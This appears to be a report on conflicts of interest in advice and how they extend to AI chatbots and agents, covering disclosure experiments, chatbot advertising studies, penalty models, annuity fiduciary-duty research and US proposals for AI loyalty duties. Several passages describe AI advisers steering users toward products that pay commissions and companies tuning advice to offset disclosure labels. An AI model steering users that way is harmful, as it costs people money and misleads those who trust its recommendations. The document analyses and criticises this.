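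Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Many advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range and gave advice outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. A doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug can usually give a plausible medical reason, and may sincerely believe it. Cain is defending earlier work, but the objection is reasonable. It implies that disclosure needs an independent way to show that advice was bad.

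A second opinion can provide this. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. The second opinion helped only when participants knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both opinions arrived at the same time. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson repeated and extended Cain and colleagues' research and also considered second opinions as a remedy.

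The wording of a disclosure matters too. People can mistake a disclosure for a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted advice more if the adviser also had to say that the law required the disclosure.

Perhaps the most promising effect of disclosure is that it can lead advisers to refuse the payments. Most experiments force a conflict of interest on the adviser, but real advisers can often refuse one. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could refuse conflicts did so when they would have to disclose them. Competition may have a similar effect without a rule. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.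 This complicates Onuchic's result, because disclosure may be least necessary in the markets where it works best.

Disclosure can also drive users away from good advice. In six experiments with 1,766 participants, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that people were more inclined to replace an adviser who disclosed a conflict of interest, even when the advice was demonstrably good. This gives advisers a reason to avoid conflicts, but it harms users when an adviser with an unavoidable conflict gives sound advice.

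### Advertisements in chatbot answers

Users often don't notice when a chatbot's answer includes an advertisement. In a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, 179 participants frequently failed to recognize personalized advertisements and sometimes preferred responses that contained undisclosed ones. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which cites this study, examined how a "Sponsored" label changes where people want an advertisement to appear.

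They took 258 conversations and inserted an advertisement at the start of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, once with the label and once without, making 18,576 judgments in total. The table gives estimated preference scores, which add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 means a position is neither favored nor disfavored.

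| Measure | Late, no label | End, no label | Late, labelled | End, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.352 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.364 |

Without a label, people preferred the advertisement late in the answer, where it blended in, but with a label they preferred it at the end. They thought they would be most likely to click on it at the end in both cases, with scores of 0.325 without a label and 0.369 with one. A label could therefore lead a company to separate the advertisement from the answer without getting fewer clicks than in other positions.

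This doesn't show that labels make people less likely to buy. Ai and colleagues compared positions within each condition but didn't compare labelled advertisements with unlabelled ones. They recorded what people said they would click on. Participants also knew they were judging advertisements, so the results are weak evidence of whether ordinary users would notice a label.

More importantly, the advertisement never affected the rest of the answer. A company that adds a clearly marked advertisement without changing its answers may steer users very little. But if a payment changes which laptop the chatbot ranks first, users can't learn that from a label on a separate advertisement. To detect the change, an audit would have to compare the recommendations with and without the payment.

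### What endorsement rules require

The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for a disclosure when an endorser has a connection to the seller that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payments, free products and employment can count. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. The guides explain how the Commission applies the federal ban on deceptive practices, but they are not binding in themselves. Onuchic notes that influencers have to mark sponsored posts as paid content.

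An endorser has to make the nature of the connection clear but doesn't have to state the amount. In the example with $5 and $1 commissions, the label "we earn a commission if you buy this" would be true of every product, so it wouldn't help users tell the two kinds apart. The adviser could keep its original rule, and the advice would still be worth $6.25. In the competitive market, the advice would be worth $12.50 only if users could see the commission on each product. But in the other market, showing those commissions would reduce the value of the advice to zero.

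Like intent disclosure, the endorsement approach is most useful on a general-purpose assistant that users expect to be impartial.

### Which findings apply to an AI adviser

The tendency to discount biased advice too little should carry over to AI advisers, because the error is the listener's. It may be worse with an AI, which can make so many claims that users have little chance of correcting for each one.

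Users will probably feel less pressure to help a chatbot than a human adviser. They can usually decide in private, take their time and leave without embarrassment. The disclosure can also come from the interface instead of the adviser, as it did in Sah and colleagues' third experiment. Users who treat a chatbot as a friend could still feel some of the pressure.

Moral licensing can only affect an adviser who was holding back. Suppose a human adviser in the product example has a conscience and sells to only 10 unsuited users in every 100, so that users gain 0.2 on average. If disclosure removes this restraint, the adviser will sell to 30 and the average gain will fall to zero. An AI trained purely to maximize sales already sells to those 30, so it has no restraint to lose. But the people who train and instruct it can feel licensed too. A product team might accept a more aggressive sales target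 because a label warns users.

Deliberate compensation applies most directly to AI, because it doesn't require the AI to have feelings or motives. Suppose users buy a product when a recommendation makes them more than 50% confident in it, and a label lowers their confidence from 60% to 45%. The company can test other versions of the advice, perhaps mentioning more of the product's strengths or fewer of its weaknesses, until confidence is back above 50%. The human advisers in the house task had to guess how much listeners would discount their advice, but a company can measure this across millions of conversations.

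Ai and colleagues' results suggest that a company could easily adapt. When they trained a small language model on their participants' judgments, its accuracy at predicting new judgments rose from 40% to 51% for labelled advertisements. None of the eight leading models they tested without this training did as well. A company with sales data could instead train a model on what users buy.

A company could also change how it gets paid, by replacing a commission on each sale with an annual partnership fee or by favoring products it owns. Cain warns that disclosure rules encourage advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger them. A rule that covered only commissions would not require the company to disclose these arrangements, even if its advice stayed the same, and a ban on commissions would not prevent them.

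AI could make second opinions much more practical, because a second system could comment on a recommendation within seconds, while the user is still deciding. That would meet the requirement that both opinions arrive together. But if both systems earned commissions from the same sellers, their agreement would only make the user more confident in biased advice.

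## Duties to act in the client's interest and bans on commissions

Disclosure leaves the adviser's reward for a sale in place. A duty to act in the client's interest makes unsuitable sales costly to the adviser, and a ban on commissions removes the reward. Neither rule restricts what the adviser can say, so it can still use any signal scheme it could before, but a more honest one may now earn it the most.

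### What the duties require

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) divides fiduciary duty, the strictest of these standards, into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to make an effort on the client's behalf, and the duty of loyalty requires the adviser to set aside any opportunity for private benefit. Advisers who break either duty may have to pay for the client's losses.

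Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, US brokers who advise ordinary investors must act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, without putting their own interest first (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*). The rule doesn't define "best interest", but *How Should You Care* (Armstrong Teasdale, 2025) explains that brokers comply by meeting four narrower obligations, which cover disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance.

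Suppose a broker can offer a client two suitable funds that hold the same investments, but one charges a percentage point more each year and pays the broker a higher commission. Under the older suitability standard, the broker can recommend the more expensive fund because it suits the client. When brokers must act in the client's interest, one who never looks for a cheaper fund breaches the duty of care, even without earning anything extra. Knowing about the cheaper fund and recommending the other for the commission breaches the duty of loyalty.

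The best-interest standard should also rule out the costly fund here, because SEC staff expect brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives (*IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*). But the broker may still accept commissions. According to K&L Gates' *SEC Adopts A New Best Interest Standard of Conduct* (2019), firms can manage a conflict of interest by disclosing it, and must reduce or eliminate it only where disclosure isn't enough. Real funds also differ in more than price, so a broker can often find some feature that justifies the costly one.

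An AI adviser could meet the duty of care more easily than a human broker, since it can compare hundreds of funds in seconds. But it could just as easily write a plausible justification for whichever fund paid the most. FindLaw's *Regulation Best Interest* defines a conflict to include interests that influence a broker "consciously or unconsciously". A similar definition for AI would cover a system that had learned from sales data to steer clients, even if nobody had told it to.

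### When a penalty changes the advice

In the product example, suppose the adviser earns a commission b on every sale. If it sells to someone the product doesn't suit, a regulator or court finds out with probability q and imposes a penalty L. A suitable sale then earns the adviser b, and an unsuitable one earns b − qL on average.

If qL is less than b, unsuitable sales are still profitable, so the adviser keeps its original scheme. 60% of users buy, and the average gain across all users is zero. If qL is greater than b, the adviser loses money on every unsuitable sale and recommends the product only to the 30% of users it suits. The average gain rises to 0.3.

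With a commission of $50, a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of $400, the adviser pays an average of $40 in penalties per unsuitable sale and keeps $10. Its profit per 100 users falls from $3,000 to $1,800, but its advice doesn't change. If the penalty rises to $600, the adviser stops making unsuitable sales. The $400 penalty protects no users but raises $1,200 per 100 users, so a regulator that counted only the fines it collected would prefer it.

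Paying the penalty to users as compensation can increase unsuitable sales. Suppose buyers recover a quarter of their losses on average, so that an unsuitable purchase leaves them 0.75 worse off instead of 1. They will then accept less reliable advice. If sales to unsuited users are still profitable after the payments, the adviser can sell to 40 of them for every 30 suited users before buying stops being worthwhile. Sales rise to 70% of users, and the average gain is still zero.

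A very large penalty can also do harm, because courts sometimes penalize suitable sales by mistake. If this happens to a fraction r of them, each suitable sale earns the adviser b − rL on average. To deter unsuitable sales without also deterring suitable ones, the penalty L has to lie between b/q and b/r. With a $50 commission (b), a 10% chance of detection (q) and a 2% chance of a wrongful penalty (r), that range is $500 to $2,500. Above $2,500, the adviser stops selling the product, and the 30 users in 100 whom it suits don't get it.

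The switch at qL = b is abrupt because every unsuitable sale earns the adviser the same amount. It becomes gradual if some users are less likely to complain than others. Suppose the chance of detection is spread evenly from 0 to 20% across the unsuited users, and users don't know their own chance. The adviser then makes unsuitable sales to the 30 users least likely to complain, and a higher penalty reduces that number. The switch is also gradual if the chance of detection grows with the number of unsuitable sales, perhaps because a pattern of complaints attracts the regulator's attention.

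| Chance of a penalty for an unsuitable sale | Penalty of $400 | Penalty of $1,000 | Penalty of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every user | 30 unsuited buyers, gain 0 | 0 unsuited buyers, gain 0.30 | 0 unsuited buyers, gain 0.30 |
| From 0 to 20%, depending on the user | 30 unsuited buyers, gain 0 | 17.5 unsuited buyers, gain 0.13 | 8.8 unsuited buyers, gain 0.21 |
| 0.25% for each unsuited buyer per 100 users | 25 unsuited buyers, gain 0.05 | 10 unsuited buyers, gain 0.20 | 5 unsuited buyers, gain 0.25 |

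The table assumes a $50 commission and shows the number of unsuited buyers per 100 users and the average user's gain. The second row has the same average chance of detection as the first, but a $1,000 penalty prevents fewer than half of the unsuitable sales. An adviser that can predict who will complain is therefore much harder to deter.

A whole market may respond gradually even if each firm switches abruptly, because firms differ. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention differences in commissions, concern for reputation and beliefs about the risk of a lawsuit. A single AI adviser serving the whole market could change its advice for everyone at once. It could also estimate qL from past complaints, so a penalty slightly below the threshold might achieve nothing.

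A penalty below the threshold can still be useful when combined with a limit on sales, because it gives the adviser a reason to choose buyers the product suits over those it doesn't.

### Annuity sales on either side of a state border

The best evidence on whether a duty changes advice comes from annuities, retirement products that insurers sell through brokers. Bhattacharya and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2025) used the fact that courts in only some US states have ruled that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Brokers who are also registered as investment advisers owe this duty under federal law in every state.

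The data cover every deferred annuity that one of the five largest US providers sold from 2013 to 2015. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared 22,472 sales in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. They then subtracted the cross-border difference among advisers whom federal law already covered. This removes the effect of anything else that changes at the border, as long as it affects both groups of advisers equally.

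Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points higher per year (standard error 0.11). This is about 9% of the average return, or about $250 a year on $100,000. These brokers sold fewer variable annuities, which put the client's money into investment funds, and more fixed indexed annuities, which protect it from losses. The variable annuities they sold offered more investment options with better ratings. Returns barely changed among advisers with a federal duty.

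The duty also reduced the number of brokerage firms by about 16%, or roughly half a firm in the average county. Opponents of fiduciary rules predict this decline, arguing that a duty only adds legal, training and paperwork costs, and that any improvement in average advice might occur just because firms that give worse advice leave.

Bhattacharya and colleagues separate the two explanations by looking at the best advice on the market. A higher fixed cost can drive firms out, but it can't make it profitable to give better advice than anyone gave before. If the duty only raised fixed costs, the range of advice would shrink at both ends. But exceptionally good sales became more common. With the duty, about 3.3% of brokers' sales had returns more than one percentage point above those of comparable sales, compared with 1.3% without it. Some of the effect must therefore come from the duty making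 bad advice less profitable.

They also estimate a model in which each firm decides whether to enter a county and each adviser decides how far to distort the advice. The cost of breaking the duty rises with the distortion, so advisers reduce the distortion gradually instead of switching at a threshold. In the model, higher fixed costs explain only 2% of the improvement in advice but nearly all of the fall in the number of firms. In simulations, making the duty up to three times as strict keeps improving the advice, although more firms leave.

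In the model, a duty also appears to work better than shutting down the worst firms, because firms don't differ very much in the quality of their advice and closing a few gives the others no reason to improve.

However, firms that operated both in states with the duty and in states without it did not sell annuities with higher risk-adjusted returns where the duty applied. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that this could reflect chance in which firms operate in several markets, and most other features of the annuities did improve within firms. Still, the result leaves some doubt about how much of the gain came from the same firms giving better advice.

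The study also covers only one provider, so it can't show whether clients would have done better with another company's annuity or with none. It calculates returns as if clients always made the best use of their contracts, although the estimate changes only slightly, to 23 basis points, if 1% of clients cash out early each year. Other researchers can't fully rerun the analysis because the published files replace some of the restricted data with synthetic data.

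In *Do Fiduciary Rules Work, or Do They Backfire?* (2019), the trade journalist Kerry Pechter called the first draft's findings inconclusive and questioned whether the researchers understood annuities and how firms sell them. But he accepted that they had unusually detailed data and some basis for concluding that fiduciary rules don't necessarily backfire.

The fixed costs also matter because an AI adviser with many users could justify spending more on them than a small broker could. Some of the spending that Bhattacharya and colleagues describe, such as keeping records and managing relationships with clients, reduces a firm's risk of a lawsuit without improving its advice. In the product example with a $600 penalty, suppose the adviser could cut the chance of detection from 10% to 5%. Unsuitable sales would become profitable again and earn it another $600 per 100 users, so it would pay up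 to $6 per user for this protection. That comes to $1,200 for a local broker with 200 clients and $6 million for a company with a million users.

### How brokers responded to a federal proposal

In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) studied what drives annuity sales and how a proposed federal duty changed them. They collected data on 2,199 variable annuities from 98 insurers between 2005 and 2020, including the commissions that insurers reported to the SEC. The average commission was about 6% of the client's investment. The insurer pays the commission, so a client who knows an annuity's costs and features has no reason to care how large the commission is. If annuities with higher commissions sell better than otherwise similar ones, it is probably because brokers recommend them more.

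An extra percentage point of commission was associated with 18% higher sales, and a cut of one percentage point in annual expenses with 42% higher sales. To compare these figures, Egan and colleagues convert the annual saving into a lump sum, which is worth 8.56% of the investment over 15 years at a discount rate of 8%. A benefit to the client worth 1% of the investment is therefore associated with about 4.9% higher sales (42/8.56), so sales are almost four times as sensitive to a benefit to the broker as to an equal benefit to the client.

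Unmeasured differences between annuities could distort this comparison, so Egan and colleagues also compared versions of the same annuity that differed only in fees, commissions and how long clients had to leave their money in. Versions with higher commissions still sold better.

In February 2015, President Obama announced a plan to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers who handled retirement savings. The Department of Labor issued the rule in April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018, before it had taken full effect. Most of the response came before the Department issued the rule. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, sales of the most expensive quarter of variable annuities fell by 52%, while sales of the cheapest quarter fell by 9%.

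Insurers also adapted, closing expensive annuities to new customers and introducing cheaper ones. After 2015, sales became about twice as sensitive to expenses. But they remained just as sensitive to commissions once Egan and colleagues allowed for expenses and other features. The threat of a duty seems to have made expensive products harder to sell without weakening the effect of a higher commission on the choice between products that cost clients the same. The penalty calculation would predict this if brokers expected legal trouble only over costs that a court could easily see.

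The figures also suggest that compensation alone would be a weak deterrent. An annuity with annual expenses one percentage point higher cost the client 8.56% of the investment and paid the broker about 1.9 percentage points more in commission, or 0.7 after allowing for its other features. If brokers only had to repay the client's loss, selling the costlier annuity would stay profitable until about 22% of clients recovered their money, or 8% using the lower commission figure. Clients rarely even complain, and brokerages owned by insurers received only 0.19 complaints about variable annuities per 100 brokers each year. The proposed rule probably worked because firms also feared class actions and regulatory penalties.

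Sheryl Moore, who runs a market research company for the annuity industry, criticized an early draft. Moore (2020), in *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry’s Attention*, makes three objections that would matter if they held:

- Insurers report the highest commission they might pay. Moore knew of none above 8%, while the data go up to 16%, and the brokerage firm takes a share before the individual broker sees any of it.
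- Sales of all annuities fell because the rule forced the whole industry to overhaul its systems, which distracted it from selling.
- Brokerage firms withdrew some expensive versions themselves, so the fall in sales does not show that individual brokers gave better advice.

The first objection weakens the "four times" figure. Egan and colleagues reply that the reported rates match the actual contracts in the cases they could check, and that random errors in the rates would make commissions look less influential than they are. But if the reported maximum overstates some payments more than others, commissions could look either more or less influential than they are. The second objection doesn't explain why expensive annuities lost so much more than cheap ones. The third may well be right, but a firm that removes a bad product because of a legal duty is doing what the rule was meant to make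 it do. An AI company would probably comply in the same way, by changing what its system can recommend.

The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, blamed the decline on other factors, including the coronavirus pandemic, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. The pandemic can't explain the decline, which happened four years earlier.

A more serious problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the proposal. Expenses were already falling before 2015, and by early 2020 they had returned to roughly the level expected from the earlier trend. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may only have sped up changes that were coming anyway. They also can't tell whether the threat of penalties, better disclosure or greater awareness among clients made the difference.

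Their estimate of the benefit to investors has changed a lot between drafts. InvestmentNews' *Cure the harm Trump administration caused savers*, an opinion article, cites an earlier version's estimate of a 92-basis-point increase in annual returns. The 2021 version's estimate is up to about 30 basis points, close to the 25 that Bhattacharya and colleagues found with a different method.

The two sides also disagree about whether small investors lost access to advice. NAIFA, a trade association for insurance and financial advisers, cites a survey in which 53% of firms said they had limited or ended brokerage advice on retirement accounts by June 2017. The firms estimated that this affected 10.2 million accounts. Egan and colleagues found no sign that annuities with low minimum investments lost more sales than others. But they couldn't observe buyers' wealth, and a client who loses a broker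 may keep the account and get no more advice. The survey is a more direct measure of what firms did, although it comes from the firms that opposed the rule.

### Where US law stands

The Department of Labor tried again in 2024 with its Retirement Security Rule, which would have treated more brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule that July and later vacated it. The Department of Labor (2026) removed it from the federal code on 18 March 2026 and restored an older five-part test of who is a fiduciary. That test covers only people who give advice regularly, so it usually excludes a broker who makes a single recommendation. The Department does not currently plan to issue another rule.

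The SEC's best-interest standard remains in force. In May 2026, the SEC asked to extend approval for the standard's paperwork requirements (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, this standard and the fiduciary duty of investment advisers draw on the same principles. The standard applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy, so it doesn't cover most of what people ask a chatbot about, such as laptops or health insurance.

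A third rule, which the SEC proposed in 2023, would have dealt with AI more directly. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors. A firm whose software favored products that made it more money would have had to remove that effect, not just disclose it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025).

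These rules all apply only to existing categories of adviser or product, while proposals for AI fiduciaries would impose a duty on the companies behind AI advisers in general.

### Removing the payment

A regulator can also reduce what the adviser earns from a sale (b) instead of raising the expected penalty (qL). If the adviser earns nothing from a sale, even a small expected penalty is enough to stop unsuitable recommendations, so the regulator doesn't need to know how often it catches them.

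A weaker option is to make commissions equal. Moore reports that many brokerage firms responded to the 2016 rule by equalizing commissions across versions of the same annuity. An adviser that earns the same from every laptop has no reason to recommend the wrong one to a buyer who would buy the right one. But it still has an incentive to get everyone to buy a laptop, so equal commissions change nothing in the product example, which has only one product.

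The UK and the Netherlands went further and banned commissions on many financial products at the start of 2013. The UK ban covers advice on retail investments, while the Dutch ban began with mortgages, life insurance and other complex products. Clients in both countries now pay their advisers a fee. A 2014 review of the UK reforms, carried out for the regulator by the consultancy Europe Economics, found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, which suggests that commissions had influenced what clients bought. The UK also raised the qualifications that advisers needed at about the same time, so the ban may not be the only reason advice improved.

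The main concern was access to advice. In 2016, a review by the UK Treasury and the financial regulator concluded that advice was good but too expensive for many people with modest savings. Commissions on product sales had let advisers recover the cost of serving small clients. Once clients saw the price as a separate fee, many were unwilling to pay it, and many firms preferred wealthier customers.

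How much these people lost depends on what the old advice was worth. In the product example, advice that maximizes sales is worth nothing to the average user, who therefore loses nothing when it disappears. Impartial advice is worth 0.3. If it costs 0.1 to provide, a user who pays for it still gains 0.2. If it costs 0.4, nobody should buy it, and a ban on commissions leaves users with no advice and no gain. An AI adviser costs far less per conversation than a human one, so the case for letting sellers pay for the advice is weaker. But general-purpose assistants have a similar problem, because most people use them without paying and the companies need another source of income.

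Advertising is becoming that source. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, note that OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its ChatGPT advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. They model a monopoly that offers several plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. Advertising reduces how useful the answers are, for instance because a sponsored comparison favors a product that fits the user less well. It also brings in money, and better answers make it more valuable to the company. A user who values quality at θ, from 0 to 1, gets

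U = θ q (1 − δα) − T

where q is the quality of the answers, α is the amount of advertising from 0 to 1, δ is the share of quality lost at the maximum amount, and T is the price.

Ji and colleagues then cap α and let the company redesign its plans. In one worked case, maximum advertising destroys 90% of the quality.

| Limit on advertising | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.032 |
| 78% of the maximum | 0.049 |
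| Complete ban | 0.042 |

A ban helps users on the whole, but the moderate cap helps them more. Under a ban, the company gives no useful service to the half of users who value quality least, because an attractive cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch. Under the cap, advertising revenue makes it worthwhile to serve some of these users. The cap also benefits people who pay for the ad-free plan, because it makes the cheaper plans more useful and the company has to charge less for the expensive one to keep its customers.

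As the cap tightens below 78%, users' total benefit first falls as the company cuts the quality of the cheapest plans, then rises again as the cap approaches a ban. In markets where some users get no useful service even with unlimited advertising, tightening the cap slightly always hurts users as a group. A regulator would therefore need to know a good deal about the company's costs and revenue to choose a cap that helps users.

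Cheaper computing makes the choice somewhat easier. In the model, it leads the company to improve its answers, show some users fewer ads and offer an ad-free plan to more users.

The 90% loss is an extreme assumption. Ji and colleagues chose this case to show that a moderate cap can be best, not to estimate the effect of a real cap. More importantly, the users in their model know how much advertising lowers each plan's quality and choose accordingly. Users who couldn't tell that a payment had changed a recommendation would overvalue the plans with advertising, which would strengthen the case for a ban.

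Ji and colleagues leave payments for completed purchases to future research. An AI adviser might, for example, earn a commission when a user buys a laptop it recommended. A cap on advertising would do little to limit such payments unless it counted them as advertising even when nothing in the answer looked like an advertisement.

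## Extending a duty of loyalty to AI advisers

The duty that improved annuity sales applies to brokers and investment advisers. A company whose general-purpose chatbot recommends a laptop usually owes the user no such duty, however much she relies on the answer. Some proposals from legal scholars and lawmakers would require the company to be loyal to the user, while others would only stop its chatbot from posing as a professional or giving certain kinds of advice.

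### From information fiduciaries to AI fiduciaries

More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people they serve, and Balkin argued that Facebook, Google and Twitter should owe similar duties to their users. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports that by 2020 the idea had bipartisan support and US lawmakers were considering it in state and federal privacy bills.

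The best-known objection is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A platform's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and the platform earns its money by watching users and selling access to them. The paper's central claim, quoted in a later defence of Balkin on the LPE Project blog, is that the proposal would solve only a small part of the problem. Even that would require weakening either the directors' duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary law. Khan and Pozen also fear that calling platforms fiduciaries would make people complacent about the platforms' power and delay stronger regulation.

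Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would be part of the directors' job, just as obeying pollution limits is.

The product example supports Balkin on this narrow point. Once the expected penalty for an unsuitable sale exceeds the commission, loyal advice is the most profitable. But loyal advice halves sales, from 60% of users to 30%. A company that has to sell to 40% of users to cover its costs would close or look for an interpretation of "loyalty" that let it stay in business. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore strongest for companies that depend on steering users and weakest for those funded by subscriptions.

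### Three conditions for a duty

The proposal never became law. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, an April 2026 article by Marks, argues that the proposal failed because platforms lack three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by the user, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, which cultivates all three.

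A mortgage example shows how far this applies to a general chatbot. Suppose a user asks for help choosing a $300,000 loan. The chatbot recommends a 30-year mortgage at 6.5% from a lender that advertises with the chatbot's operator, and doesn't mention a similar loan at 6.25%. The recommended loan is more expensive by $49 a month, or about $17,700 over the full term. US law already bans most payments for referring borrowers to a lender, but not ordinary payments for advertising.

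The chatbot also writes poems and computer code, so it has no defined purpose until the conversation gives it one. Once it has asked about her income, savings and plans and begun to compare loans, it is doing much of a mortgage broker's work.

How much she delegates depends on what she asks for. If she asks how fixed rates work, she delegates nothing. If she asks which loan to take, she hands over the judgment but still makes the decision herself. If she tells an AI agent to apply for the best loan, she hands over both. Delegation is the hardest condition to meet for a chatbot that only talks.

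Vulnerability is the easiest condition to establish. The user has revealed her finances, and she can't see which loans the chatbot left out. The operator could answer that its terms told her not to trust the chatbot. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) notes, for example, that Google's terms tell users not to rely on its services for financial advice. Marks, however, would not let companies use standard terms of service to escape the duty.

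So the general chatbot is a borderline case, but an app sold as "your personal mortgage adviser" would clearly meet all three conditions. Marks would have courts look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people actually rely on it. Where a duty exists, it would bar companies from self-dealing, taking kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance.

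The operator could adapt to this test by dropping the word "adviser" from its marketing and training the chatbot to say regularly that it isn't one, while still having it recommend the same loan. Because Marks also counts actual reliance, these changes might not protect the operator in court, but they would make every case harder for users to win.

### The Stanford proposal

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, avoids some of this uncertainty by tying the duty to delegation. It focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel instead of only answering questions. Both the developer that trained the underlying model and the deployer that offers the agent would be fiduciaries, but only within the task the user delegated. This follows a 1974 US law on employee benefits, which makes people fiduciaries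 only to the extent that they perform certain functions. The brief proposes starting with healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

They think disclosure is useful but insufficient. It works only if the user has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if she dislikes what she learns. She may never see the options an agent rejected, and the agent may finish the purchase before she has read anything. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other companies' websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect what it recommends.

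The brief lists four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. Don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Get informed consent before using data from the task for anything else.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The paper proposes action at three levels. Technical standards bodies would develop credentials that show a bank or shop which company controls an agent and what the user has authorized. Federal regulators would register agents and collect reports of serious incidents. Congress would create the fiduciary status, pass a general privacy law and make incident reporting compulsory. Private lawsuits would not be enough, because users rarely notice this kind of disloyalty and each loses too little to sue.

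The brief describes the duty as acting in users' best interests "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". If a legislature adopted only that phrase, a company could disclose its commission and keep earning it. In the product example, informed users would still buy 60% of the time and gain nothing on average.

The second obligation is much stricter because it limits the steering itself, whether or not the company discloses it. But the word "materially" still permits some steering. If a court considered an extra $12 on a $400 hotel booking immaterial, an agent could add $12 to each of a million bookings and cost its users $12 million. An AI company could stay just below that threshold on every booking, while a human travel agent would struggle to find it.

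Genasci Smith and colleagues also disagree with Marks about who should act. They think a statute or regulation is necessary, because agency law requires the user to have direct control over the party acting for her, and she has none over the developer or deployer. Marks thinks courts can start now, because they already recognize fiduciary relationships in new settings. Both could be right about the doctrine they discuss, but courts would rule one case at a time.

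### Bills on loyalty, impersonation and advice

Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to a duty of loyalty. It would let people authorize an AI agent to shop and manage accounts for them on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The agent could not handle a purchase in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, this does not cover commissions, because the draft defines the agent as software and a commission goes to the company behind it. But the draft would also bar the agent from causing foreseeable harm or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, which would probably cover a more expensive purchase made for a commission.

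Users could not waive these duties by contract, terms of service or consent, so disclosing a conflict would not excuse disloyalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could remove a company from the register if its agents broke the duties. It would also count each affected user as a separate violation when it set fines, which would raise the expected penalty for a system that steers millions of people.

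The draft's main gap is that it appears to exclude advisers that only recommend products, because it covers agents that act for the user on a large platform. A company could therefore avoid the duty by having its chatbot choose the product, provide a link and leave the user to complete the purchase.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The firm also points out that sellers may respond to loyal agents by trying to influence the agents, for example with web pages written to sway a language model. A duty on the agent's provider would not stop sellers from doing this.

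In its original, quite different form, New York's bill S7263 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025) would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed professional practice if a person gave it. Users could have sued for damages. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the ban went far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where information ended and professional practice began. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, doubted that the bill would do much to curb unlicensed practice and expected it mainly to expose companies to more lawsuits.

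In May 2026 the New York State Senate narrowed the bill. The new version would forbid operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in ways that would be illegal for a person. The attorney general, not users, would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It would cover lawyers, doctors, psychologists and several other professions, but not mortgage brokers or financial advisers. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no vote to pass the bill, and the last step it records is a referral to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. The bill will lapse at the end of the year if the legislature doesn't pass it.

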